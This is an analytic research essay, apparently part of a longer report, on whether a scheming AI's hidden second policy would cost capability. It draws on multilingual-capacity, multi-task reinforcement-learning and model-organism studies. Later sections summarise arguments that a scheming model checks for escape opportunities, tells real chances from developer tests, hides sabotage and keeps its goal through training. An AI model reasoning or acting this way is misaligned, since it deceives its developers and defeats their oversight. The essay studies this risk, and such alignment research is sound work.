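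For now, the evidence suggests that both causes contribute. The performance lost when languages share a network can therefore overstate the storage they need, since better training can remove some of the loss. The storage X-MOD needs for an added language can understate what an ordinary network needs, because X-MOD receives a label specifying which modules to use. An ordinary network has no such label and runs all its parameters on every token, so it must learn to keep one language's parameters from interfering with the others.

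## How much capacity extra languages need in principle

The losses in trained networks depend partly on how those networks learn, so they don't measure how much room extra languages need. Bafna and colleagues proved that if a network arranged its languages perfectly, the size of its representations would need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. But the proof covers how a network arranges meanings and leaves out most of what it has to store about each language.

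### What a perfect arrangement requires

A network represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Bafna and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the number of dimensions in an embedding, which is the length of the list. The cosine between two embeddings, like the cosine between two gradients, measures how similar their directions are.

Let z(c) be the embedding of concept c in a good reference space, such as that of a strong English model, and let x(c, ℓ) be the embedding of the same concept in language ℓ. Bafna and colleagues require every language to rank similarities in the same order as the reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark", then "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "Bellen". In symbols, for any concepts c, c′, d and d′,

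cos(z(c), z(c′)) ≤ cos(z(d), z(d′)) exactly when cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c′, ℓ)) ≤ cos(x(d, ℓ), x(d′, ℓ))

Translations must also lie closer together than different concepts do, whatever the languages. For two different concepts c and c′ and any languages ℓ, m and n,

cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c, m)) > cos(x(c, ℓ), x(c′, n))

A space could satisfy both conditions by putting "dog" and "Hund" at the same point, but then the network couldn't distinguish the two languages. Bafna and colleagues therefore also require the cosine between any two distinct points to stay below a limit that is less than 1 and doesn't depend on the number of languages.

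### A concept vector joined to a language vector

Their construction gives each language a short vector u(ℓ) and attaches it to the end of the concept vector. If both vectors have length 1, the embedding is

x(c, ℓ) = [z(c), u(ℓ)] / √2

The cosine between two embeddings is then the average of the cosine between their concepts and the cosine between their languages.

In this example, the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat", and the language vectors are (1, 0) for English and (0.96, 0.28) for German. The embedding of "Hund" is (1, 0, 0.96, 0.28) divided by √2. The cosines are as follows.

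| Pair | Between concepts | Between languages | Between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, Hund | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Hund, Katze | 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| dog, Katze | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Each word's translation is its nearest neighbour, and no two words have the same embedding. The similarity of "dog" and "cat" is also the same in both languages. With more concepts, the ranking would still match the reference space, because the cosine between two embeddings in the same language is (c + 1)/2, where c is the cosine between their concepts.

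The language vectors have to be more similar to each other than any two concept vectors are. If the cosine between the English and German vectors were 0.6, "dog" and "Hund" would have a cosine of 0.80, and "dog" would be closer to "cat" than to "Hund".

### Why the dimensions grow so slowly

All the language vectors must therefore fit into a narrow cone while staying a minimum angle apart. If their cosines must lie between 0.9 and 0.99, the angles between them must be between about 8 and 26 degrees, and only four directions fit in two dimensions. The number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of languages.

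To prove this, Bafna and colleagues take a cone narrow enough that no two directions inside it are too far apart, and add directions at least 8 degrees from each other until no more fit. Every point in the cone is then within 8 degrees of a chosen direction, since otherwise another would fit. Small caps of radius 8 degrees around the chosen directions therefore cover the cone, so the number of directions is at least the area of the cone's cap divided by the area of one small cap. With these limits, that ratio grows by a factor of about 1.6 per dimension, so doubling the number of languages takes about one and a half more dimensions.

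The number of dimensions must grow at least logarithmically with the number of languages, L. A concept's versions in the L languages must stay a minimum angle apart, and the number of directions that can be this far apart grows at most exponentially with the number of dimensions.

For 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world, Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough. They give all the language vectors one shared component and choose the other 29 at random. The chance that a given pair ends up too close or too far apart is about 3.3 in 100 million. There are 24.5 million pairs, so the expected number of bad pairs is 0.82. Because this is less than one, some choice of vectors must have no bad pairs.

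Adding thirty dimensions to the smaller XLM-R's 768 would make it 4% wider. If all parts of each layer widened in proportion, the layers would need about 8% more parameters.

### What happened in small trained networks

Bafna and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on up to 100 languages and measured how well the embeddings met the conditions. They compared each text's 20 nearest neighbours with those in a strong English model, and checked whether the text's translation was the closest text in the other language. They also measured the training loss on held-out text.

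The researchers ran eight versions of the experiment. The total amount of text was either fixed at 500 million tokens or grew with the number of languages, and the languages had either equal or realistic shares of it. They averaged the results over either all the training languages or the same ten, which had plenty of text.

In four of the eight versions, every measure got worse as languages were added. In the other four, at least one measure held steady or improved, generally because the tested languages kept most of their text. For example, results stayed stable when each language had 50 million tokens of its own. In one of the four versions that declined, no language lost text, but the average fell because it came to include more languages with little text.

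The experiment therefore shows little evidence of a capacity shortage, although 50 million tokens per language may be too few to use up the capacity of even a small network. Kesen and colleagues trained far longer on each language and did find a performance loss with the amount of text per language held constant.

The trained networks did not use the compact arrangement from the proof. In the one version where the average over all languages did not fall, the directions that distinguish languages came to occupy about half of the available dimensions. They also overlapped with the directions that distinguish concepts, which the proof's arrangement keeps separate. But the networks may have had spare dimensions, so this doesn't show that they needed that many.

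### From dimensions to parameters

The theorem shows where embeddings could go, but a network also has to compute the right embedding for each text. The spelling of "Hund" doesn't indicate that it belongs next to "dog", so the network must store that link and a similar one for every other German word. The theorem assumes all of these links are already in place.

Storing and using such links can take far more parameters than the number of dimensions suggests. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that represent more features than they have neurons. These networks can represent m features with as few as about log m neurons. But for a broad class of problems, including rearranging features and combining them in pairs, computing m features takes at least on the order of m log m parameters.

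Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found a similar difference in trained networks. They trained one-layer networks to memorize random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and searched for the narrowest network that got every fact right. As the number of facts increased from 45 to 49,920, the width needed grew only logarithmically, to about 19 dimensions. But the vocabulary, which had a row for every subject and object, grew in proportion to the number of facts and ended up with 99% of the parameters. At the six largest dataset sizes, the networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, so the total number of parameters still grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

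### How many bits a parameter stores

A simple counting argument explains why facts need parameters in proportion to their number. If each parameter stores b bits, P parameters have 2^(bP) distinguishable settings. N independent facts with V possible answers each can be combined in V^N ways. A network that can learn any of these combinations must therefore satisfy

bP ≥ N log₂ V

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) proves a bound of this form, but the value of b has to come from experiments.

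In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much a network can store by training networks on invented biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, chosen almost entirely at random so that the network couldn't work out one from another. One person's details, excluding the name, amount to about 47.6 bits, including 16 for the birth date. They calculated how much a network had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct names and details.

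Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times reached a peak of 2 bits per parameter or slightly more, but never above 2.3. This held across several architectures and sizes from 1 million to 500 million parameters. With 100 exposures per fact, the peak was about 1 bit. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits of precision barely changed capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

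Later estimates vary with the material and the method. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random token sequences and found about 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their method with random labels and got 0.78. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.00 bits per parameter in a small set of parameters added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The results of Basareh and colleagues are close to the original estimate for facts. Two bits per parameter therefore remains a reasonable figure for well-learned facts, but it could be off by a factor of two or more in a different setting.

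Ordinary training text also contains much that isn't worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times in training. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half. Languages are easy to tell apart, which might protect one language from poor text in another in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

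### What languages can and cannot share

Languages can share the concept of a dog, the fact that Paris is the capital of France and the rules of arithmetic, but not the word "Hund", the gender of German nouns or a fact that appears only in German text. Bafna and colleagues assume that all languages have the same concepts, related in the same ways, and acknowledge that concepts specific to one language would need more dimensions.

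We can use the figure of 2 bits per parameter to estimate how many parameters are needed to store material that only one language uses. The first three rows are illustrations, and the last uses Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

| Material | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of 20,000 nouns, with three genders | 32,000 | 16,000 |
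| Links from 30,000 words to 30,000 shared concepts | 446,000 | 220,000 |
| Details of a million people | 47.6 million | 24 million |
| As much as English Wikipedia and textbooks | Up to 14 billion | Up to 7 billion |

Words take up very little storage by this count. In practice, a standard model uses about a hundred times as many parameters for them, because 30,000 vocabulary entries of 768 numbers each come to 23 million. Words also have several meanings, irregular forms and typical contexts, so the table understates what a network must learn about them. It also understates grammar, which involves much more than noun gender.

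Facts can take up far more capacity. Storing those about the million people would take about 9% of the smaller XLM-R's 270 million parameters, but only 0.3% of a network with 8 billion. An added language may therefore need capacity mainly for information found only in its text. This fits the stable English scores in the experiment with machine-translated documents.

For comparison, the law of Longpre and colleagues adds 1.5 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter network for a second language. Those parameters could hold 3 billion bits. A second language may bring that much new material, or trained networks may share less between languages than they could.

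### Training may store the same content twice

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether networks share parameters across languages where they can. They made several copies of the vocabulary and encoded each portion of an English corpus with one of them. The network started with no link between "apple" in one copy and "apple" in another, as if they were words from different languages. The copies had the same grammar and kind of content, so the network could have used nearly all its parameters for all of them.

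It mostly failed to do so. In a model with 14.7 million parameters, the final loss was 3.93 with one copy, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four. Extra copies also raised the loss in models of about a billion parameters. However, when all copies of a word started training with the same embedding, the model did as well as with a single copy. A shared solution therefore existed, but training didn't reach it from the usual random starting point.

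The models quickly learned to translate almost perfectly between the copies, but with two copies this did not lower the loss on ordinary text. With eight copies, translations did lower it once there were enough of them, which in the billion-parameter model meant encoding half the data as translation pairs.

Copied vocabularies are a deliberately hard case, because real languages share names, numerals and borrowed words, which may help a network connect them. But in a test with English and Chinese, models with 87 to 620 million parameters did only slightly better with an ordinary shared vocabulary than with two separate ones. These models trained only briefly, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about larger ones.

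Studies of factual knowledge also find incomplete sharing. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), small networks learned facts written in synthetic languages. Some could eventually recall every fact across languages, while others never could. One network could recall years across languages, but not cities. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that recall in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B depended mainly on how often a fact appeared, although some rare facts carried over from English. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), an English model trained further on Persian transferred only a small fraction of its English knowledge.

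A model that can't recall a fact in a second language may still have stored it only once, in a form it can't retrieve from that language. A fact takes extra capacity only when the training text gives it in several languages and the model learns it separately in each. In the worst case, the details of a million people described in fifty languages would take 1.2 billion parameters instead of 24 million.

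## Capability costs measured in networks trained to hold several policies

A network stores mostly words, grammar and facts for each language, which may be a poor guide to what it needs for a second way of acting. Reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward, offers a closer comparison. Researchers have trained single networks to play several video games or to control a robot in several tasks, and some have compared them with a separate network for each task. The evidence from language models is thinner and comes mainly from models that researchers deliberately gave an unwanted behaviour.

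### Several Atari games in one network

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, started with networks that had each learned one Atari game. Each had about 1.7 million parameters and picked the available action with the highest estimated future reward. The researchers then trained one network with 1.9 million parameters on three games, Freeway, Pong and Q*bert. The games shared about 90% of its parameters. Each game also had its own small output section, and a label determined which section the network used, much as in X-MOD.

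When the shared network learned by trial and error, as the single-game networks had, it reached only 83.5% of their scores on average. Rusu and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to copy the choices of trained networks (the teachers). The distilled three-game network scored 116.9% of its teachers' average. But distillation also improved networks that played only one game, so the better comparison is with single-game students. In the table, 100% is the score of the original single-game networks, and the figure for three separate students is calculated from the paper's scores for each.

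| Games | Networks | Training | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One shared | Trial and error | 1.88 million | 83.5% |
| 3 | One shared | Distillation | 1.88 million | 116.9% |
| 3 | Three separate | Distillation | 1.69 million each | 117.4% |
| 10 | One shared | Distillation | 6.76 million | 89.3% |
| 10 | Ten separate | Distillation | 428,000 each | 108.3% |
| 10 | Ten separate | Distillation | 113,000 each | 101.7% |
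| 10 | Ten separate | Distillation | 62,000 each | 83.9% |

With distillation, a network of nearly the same size held three policies almost as well as one. Freeway and Pong are weak tests because the teachers already played them almost perfectly. Q*bert left more room for a difference, and there the shared network reached 150% of its teacher's score, compared with 155% for the student trained on Q*bert alone. The poor result from trial and error must therefore come mostly from how the network learned. Rusu and colleagues suggest three causes: interference between the policies, different reward scales in different games, and the instability of learning to estimate future rewards.

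Sharing one network among ten games lowered the average score. The shared network beat its teachers in five games, reaching 154.7% of its teacher's score in Seaquest, but only 31.8% in Space Invaders. An overall shortage of parameters probably wasn't the cause, because ten separate students with 113,000 parameters each did better with a sixth of the total. The equal-partition baseline would give each game 676,000 parameters, and single-game students with fewer than that scored 108.3%. The shared network therefore did worse than separate networks of the same total size would have, even though it had about 3,400 hours of recorded play per game to learn from, compared with 500 for each separate student.

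The shared network could still have been short of capacity in its first layer, which had 64 filters for detecting simple patterns in the image. The ten small networks had 160 between them, and Atari games look so different that they may have few patterns in common.

The separate students also show that a finished policy can fit in a much smaller network. On average, students with 7% of their teachers' parameters matched their teachers' performance. Rusu and colleagues argue that learning a policy by trial and error takes more capacity than representing the final one, because the network has to represent a series of changing policies along the way. When they trained one network by trial and error on all ten games together, it did no better than chance on most of them.

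In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained much larger networks on 41 Atari games. The networks learned to predict the next action in recordings of other agents' play, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. Their input contained no label for the game, so they had to recognize it from the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the largest network, with 200 million parameters, averaged 126%. A network with 40 million parameters averaged 95% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest network was trained only once, but the 31-point gap is much larger than that standard deviation.

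Networks that specialized in one game still did best. But the specialists also differed from the shared network in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much performance a network loses by learning several games. Lee and colleagues did not train their own design from scratch on one game at a time.

The averages also leave out the top and bottom quarters of the games, so a complete failure in a few games would not show. In Bank Heist, the 200-million-parameter network scored 5 points, while a shared network with 10 million parameters, trained by trial and error, scored 1,070. A network can evidently play most games well and still fail at one that a much smaller shared network can play.

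### Robot control in larger networks

More recent work on robot control finds that sharing can help. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) used 283 simulated tasks, most of them in robot control, and networks with up to 1 billion parameters. No network learned all 283 tasks; the largest group had 85, in which a robot hand handled objects of different shapes. Networks trained on a group of tasks outperformed networks trained by the same method on one task. On 20 difficult humanoid tasks, the shared network learned about twice as efficiently from its experience as single-task networks did.

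On nine humanoid movement tasks, gradient conflicts became less frequent as the networks grew. A version with a separate output section for each task beat single-task networks only above a certain size, much as only the larger CLIP network benefited from extra languages. A version that instead used a learned vector to identify the task did better at every size tested.

Nauman and colleagues found that increasing network size helped only in combination with other changes. Networks of an ordinary design performed worse as they grew, even when trained on several tasks. The best networks had layers designed to keep training stable and a loss less sensitive to differences in reward between tasks. Increasing the network's size accounted for about 60% of the total improvement.

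Sharing may have taken up capacity despite the gain over single-task networks. Many of these tasks involve the same robot body, so practice at walking can help with running. This positive transfer may have outweighed the dilution of capacity, as it does for languages with little text. Two policies with less in common would gain less from each other.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained networks on 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. They repeated each experiment ten times. Several earlier designs keep tasks partly apart inside the network. A plain network widened to have as many parameters as one of these designs performed as well as that design or better. Widening it further brought smaller and smaller gains. The widest networks had 4,096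 units per layer, or roughly 34 million parameters. The study included no single-task networks, so its results can't show how much performance is lost when tasks share a network.

The method trains two kinds of network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. With ten tasks, narrowing the actor from 1,024 units per layer to 400 or even 200 made little difference, but narrowing the critic by the same amount made performance drop a lot. So the ten policies fit into a fairly small network, and most of the capacity went to the estimates used in learning them. This agrees with the small size of the distilled Atari students.

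McLean and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input. Among networks trained on ten tasks, the widest had the most dormant neurons, but networks trained on fifty tasks had almost none at any width. A large network trained on few tasks may therefore have spare capacity, which would let it learn another policy with little loss of capability. But the researchers treat dormant neurons as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn, so the spare capacity may not be easy to use.

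### Language models with a deliberately added behaviour

A network that plays several games still differs quite a bit from a language model with a hidden second policy. To study problems like hidden policies, researchers build "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show an unwanted behaviour. They can check whether this training reduces general abilities by comparing a model organism with the model it was made from.

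*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this comparison for a range of model organisms. It reports that some kept their scores on benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, but their ability to follow instructions dropped considerably and their perplexity rose. Testing only MMLU might have missed the harm from the added behaviour.

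The post also measures how coherent a model's preferences are. Among ordinary models from the same developer, coherence generally rises with capability, although less regularly among the most capable ones. Nearly every model organism was less coherent than its original model. The Emergent Misalignment models come in several sizes, and coherence fell at every size. It fell less in the weaker models, which were less coherent to begin with. This pattern does not support the idea that larger models lose less capacity, though a fall in coherence does not directly measure lost capacity.

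These losses look much bigger than the loss from adding a language to a large network, but fine-tuning can damage a model even when it adds no unwanted behaviour. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, another LessWrong post, describes models fine-tuned on a different model's answers to ordinary chat prompts. The researchers tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, general knowledge and mathematics. Scores often fell, even though the training text was unrelated to the benchmarks.

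The fine-tuned models had picked up a new style of reasoning. A little more training, also on text unrelated to the benchmarks, restored the old style and with it most of the lost performance. The models must have kept most of what they needed for the tasks. A shortage of capacity can't explain a loss so easily reversed, because the models had the same number of parameters throughout.

A drop in capability after fine-tuning can therefore overstate the loss caused by a second policy. It would be better to compare the model with a control fine-tuned by the same method on the same amount of text, but without the unwanted behaviour. Any remaining difference would be easier to attribute to the behaviour itself. Even then, a model organism might not hold two policies, because fine-tuning may have changed how it behaves in every situation. In that case, the original policy would no longer share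 the network's parameters with the new one.

### How small a cost the tests could detect

A test with 200 problems can reveal a large loss but not a small one. If a model answers 80% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. Giving both models the same problems makes the comparison more precise, because only the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If the models differ in this way on 5% of the problems, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about

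1.96 × √(0.05/200) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. If their scores are equal, the test makes a loss of more than about three points unlikely, but the true loss could easily be one point. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,900 problems, and reducing it to half a point about 7,700. More problems don't help if the benchmark measures the wrong ability, as the model organisms with unchanged MMLU scores show.

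Prediction loss is more sensitive than benchmark scores because every token in the test text provides a measurement. It showed the small decline in English that Foroutan and colleagues could not confirm with benchmarks. But fine-tuning that changes a model's style can make it worse at predicting ordinary text without reducing what it can do, so interpreting a rise in perplexity requires the same kind of control model as interpreting a fall in a benchmark score.

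The behaviours in model organisms are also usually small. A model that can already argue for either side of a question needs little extra storage to switch sides under some condition, because it can use the same vocabulary, facts and reasoning for both and only has to add the condition and the switch. A policy that pursues its own goals through long and varied tasks might need to store more. Experiments with simple switches could therefore underestimate how much capability a network would lose to such a policy, even with perfect measurements.

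Fine-tuning experiments could also overestimate the capability loss, because fine-tuning changes parameters that the model already uses for other things. A policy learned earlier in training might share those parameters with less damage. The Atari results show how much the learning method can matter, since the same three policies in a network of the same size scored 83.5% with one method and 116.9% with another.

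Researchers also put these behaviours into the models deliberately, by rewarding them directly in training. Such training can preserve a behaviour even if the behaviour makes the model worse at everything else. The resulting scores can help estimate how much the behaviour lowers performance, but ordinary training might have removed an equally harmful behaviour or never produced it.

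## What the language results imply about a hidden second policy

The experiments on game-playing networks and model organisms don't measure what a model would lose by scheming in an ordinary training run. Any estimate has to come from an argument, and the argument that this loss works against scheming has four premises:

1. A scheming model needs something that an honest model does not, such as extra skills or extra reasoning.
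2. This takes up parameters or computation.
3. The model therefore has less of them for its training tasks and does worse at those tasks.
4. Training responds to the difference strongly enough to remove the scheming or to stop it from developing.

The language experiments are mostly relevant to the claim that a network performs worse when it has more to store. They support this claim for small networks, but the effect is much weaker in large ones. They can't show whether a scheming model has more to store than an honest one, which here means a model that does its training tasks with no further goal behind them.

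### The case for a real cost

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning that a scheming model has to do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking whether it could escape its developers' control or take power, without falling for fake opportunities they set up as tests. If it also sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to hide the sabotage.

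Carlsmith thinks that deciding to do well in training may be easy, but that recognizing a real opportunity could take a lot of checking. He compares it to choosing when to break the law in a surveillance state, where the police control much of what people see and keep trying to trick them into crimes. A model risks exposure if it checks too little, but checking takes computation away from its task. Sabotage is harder still, and it lowers the training score if the sabotaged work is scored.

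Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much computation this reasoning would take. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If it needs ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, and can't start on the task until then, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. He calls the estimate hazy because a network might do this reasoning in parallel with the task or remember the conclusion from earlier. But the estimate leaves out the checking, which he expects to be harder.

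Carlsmith makes a more speculative argument about what the network stores. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks for a million years, one for a payment at the end and the other out of love for stacking bricks. The second person will probably stack better, because they will have built up tastes and habits that are all about bricks. In the same way, a network whose parameters all serve the training task directly might outperform one that does the task for the sake of something else. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument, though it is the part of his case that most resembles capacity dilution.

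### The case for a negligible cost

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that a scheming model may need fewer parameters than an honest one. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well on demanding tasks needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so only the goal differs. An honest model must store what its developers want, which may be complicated. A scheming model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what training rewards.

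Hubinger accepts that a scheming model is slower because working this out takes computation. But the result takes up no parameters, because it exists only in activations, the temporary numbers the network computes for each input.

In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of the same report, Carlsmith doubts that the saving in parameters is large. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty and uses at most 1% of its parameters for them. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the network. A scheming model also needs these concepts to predict what training rewards, so it saves only on the link between its goal and a concept. Picking out one concept from 2^50 takes 50 bits, which Carlsmith counts as 50 parameters. He adds that the extra reasoning involved in scheming might also need parameters, which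 would offset the saving.

Carlsmith compares a loss of 0.1% of computation with a saving of at most 0.0001% of parameters, and concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more. But he thinks both differences could easily be too small to affect the outcome. Training may have what he calls slack, meaning that it tolerates small inefficiencies, and choices such as how much room the model gets for written reasoning, or when training stops, could easily have larger effects.

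His calculation describes a network that answers in a single pass. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write out long chains of intermediate steps, so ten extra steps are an even smaller share of their computation. The 2025 forum post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that this extra computation probably doesn't matter for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without human examples of reasoning. The author proposes starting that training with a model that already writes a short passage of scheming at the top of its reasoning, and forecasts a 75% chance that the training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for length. The post reports no such experiment.

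The same author has nonetheless become less worried about scheming. In the post, the estimated chance of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about 25% to about 15%. The main reasons are that reasoning models learn most of what they know from human text, which rarely contains helpful experts who are secretly scheming, and that reinforcement learning adds too little information to move the models far from what they learned there. Because these reasons have little to do with capability, scheming could be unlikely even if it took up almost none of a model's capacity.

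### Could scheming improve training performance?

Hubinger also disputes that scheming makes a model worse at its training tasks. Early in training, a model may learn a rough substitute for what its developers want. One game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always on that side. Such a model can know which behavior is rewarded and still score poorly because it has a different goal. If training turns the substitute into a long-term goal, the model has a reason to use everything it knows about training to score well, and its score rises at once.

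This compares a scheming model with an imperfect honest one. Hubinger assumes that a fully trained honest model would score just as well as the scheming model, whose extra reasoning would then be only a disadvantage. But he argues that training may reach the scheming model sooner, because an honest model has to acquire the right goal bit by bit, while a scheming model improves as soon as its knowledge does.

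A comment under the post on reasoning models is some evidence that reasoning about training can survive training. It describes an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned at great length about how its answers would be scored, and reports that the model's awareness of its situation increased during reinforcement learning. The post's author replied that the examples came from tests with prompts that encouraged such behaviour. Guessing how an answer will be scored can also raise the score, which may have offset the resources this reasoning used, but looking for a chance to escape would not have that benefit.

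### One policy or two?

On Hubinger's account, a scheming model has only one policy, which is to do whatever best serves its long-term goal. During training this means doing the tasks well, and after training it may mean something else. The model would not need a separate set of skills for each, just as an embezzler who works diligently for years before taking the money doesn't need two sets of accounting skills. The term "second policy" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a separate set of skills stored alongside the first, much like a second language.

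If this is right, capacity dilution hardly applies, because the network doesn't need to store a second set of skills. The overhead is the extra reasoning, which the language experiments didn't measure.

The objection is most convincing for a model that reasons explicitly from a goal to its actions. But much of what a network does may depend on learned habits. Training would then have given it good habits for its tasks but little practice at taking power, which would require further skills. A model also comes closer to holding two policies if, like some of the model organisms, it responds to a trigger phrase with behaviour it never shows otherwise.

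Even a single policy can take up storage. Carlsmith points out that a model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of working it out each time. This would save computation but use parameters. Training might then preserve the stored conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, since the goal no longer contributes to the score. The model would then stop scheming without losing any capability.

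### How a second policy differs from a second language

The language results apply best to a second policy with skills or habits of its own. Even then, several differences change the estimate.

A second policy would probably need less extra capacity than a second language, mainly because it overlaps more with what the network already has. A second language brings new words and grammar, and often new facts, whereas a second policy can use the network's existing vocabulary, facts and most of its skills. Longpre and colleagues found less interference between languages that share a script or belong to the same family, and two policies applied to the same text share even more. Bafna and colleagues proved that a short vector attached to a shared concept can be enough to tell languages apart. By the same construction, two extra dimensions could mark which of two policies applies, although the network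 would still have to compute the mark and act on it.

Overlap also makes the two policies harder to keep apart. The forum post on reasoning models notes that the same parameters produce a model's quick answers and its long chains of reasoning, so traits learned in one tend to appear in the other. Its author gives an 80% chance that training a model to behave well when it answers directly, but to scheme when it reasons at length, would take at least 1.5 times as many examples as training only the scheming. A second policy could therefore be difficult to learn even if it takes little capacity to store.

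Translation is another reason for caution about overlap. When one network translated from English into two languages, it did each task about as well as it would have with half the parameters. Two policies may also have to produce different outputs from nearly the same input, which would raise the estimate of how much capacity a second policy needs. However, German and Chinese translations differ in almost every word, while a scheming model would act like an honest one nearly all the time.

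The two competences also differ in how much training they take. In most of the language experiments, each added language received its own share of the text, often an equal one. The translation tasks with small shares took only a few percent of the main task's effective parameters. A hidden policy with no training examples would take no text from the training tasks, which lowers the estimate further. But networks don't learn a language without text, so the language experiments did not test this case. A hidden policy that develops without examples would have to grow out of what the model learns for other reasons.

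Recognizing when to switch is probably harder for a scheming model than for a multilingual one, which raises the estimate. A few words are usually enough to identify a language, and writers don't try to disguise one language as another. A scheming model has to tell a real opportunity from a test that its developers designed to look like one. Mistakes also lower its training score. If it acts on a false opportunity in one training episode out of a thousand, and scores nothing in those episodes, its average score falls by 0.1%.

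Training can respond to such mistakes much more easily than to a shortage of capacity, because a failed attempt to escape produces a bad score directly linked to the attempt, while a shortage makes the model slightly worse at many tasks. But Hubinger expects that training would often make the model more cautious about when to act, because this is a smaller change than giving it a different goal.

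Every language in the mixture contributes to the training loss, so training gives it parameters and maintains them. If a separate hidden policy never affects the loss, nothing leads training to give it many parameters, which lowers the estimate, and training may overwrite those it has. Overwriting offers no such protection if the model has only one policy, because the scheming is then the reason it does well in training. Hubinger argues that such a model's goal would be stable, since changing it would no longer reduce the loss.

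The language results are mostly about storage. An ordinary network performs the same number of steps per token however many languages it knows, and adding experts removed most of the penalty with almost no extra computation per token. A scheming model may also need extra steps on every task, which would add to any estimate based on languages. Carlsmith and Hubinger both regard these extra steps as the clearest disadvantage of scheming and consider storage less important.

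### Two estimates of the storage cost

One way to estimate how much extra storage a second policy would need is to treat it as a second language. Under the scaling law of Longpre and colleagues, a network needs about 18% more parameters to hold two languages as well as it holds one, which is 180 billion more for a network with a trillion parameters. If the network's size is fixed, adding the second language raises the capacity term of the loss by about 8%.

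This assumes that the second policy has as much content of its own as a typical language, shares as much with the first policy as languages share with each other, and gets an equal part of the training. It also assumes that a law fitted to networks with at most about 8 billion parameters holds for a network more than a hundred times as large.

Another approach is to guess how much information the second policy doesn't share with the first. Suppose it is 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the figure for well-learned facts, storing it would take 40 million parameters, or 0.004% of a trillion-parameter model.

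The 10 megabytes is an arbitrary figure, so the table shows how the result depends on it.

| Information not shared | Parameters needed | Share of 8 billion | Share of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobytes | 20,000 | 0.00025% | 0.000002% |
| 10 megabytes | 40 million | 0.5% | 0.004% |
| 1 gigabyte | 4 billion | 50% | 0.4% |

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* estimates that reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model a few megabytes of information, based on how much text is enough to teach the original model the new abilities. Most of this information is techniques for particular kinds of problem. Getting the model to try hard and use what it already knows probably takes a few kilobytes at most. If a disposition to scheme is about as simple, the first row is more realistic, and 10 megabytes would leave room for a good deal of specialized skill.

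For a trillion-parameter network, treating the second policy as a language gives an estimate of 180 billion parameters. This is 4,500 times as large as the estimate from treating the policy as 10 megabytes of information. At 2 bits each, 180 billion parameters could hold 45 gigabytes, which is a lot for a policy that can use the network's existing knowledge.

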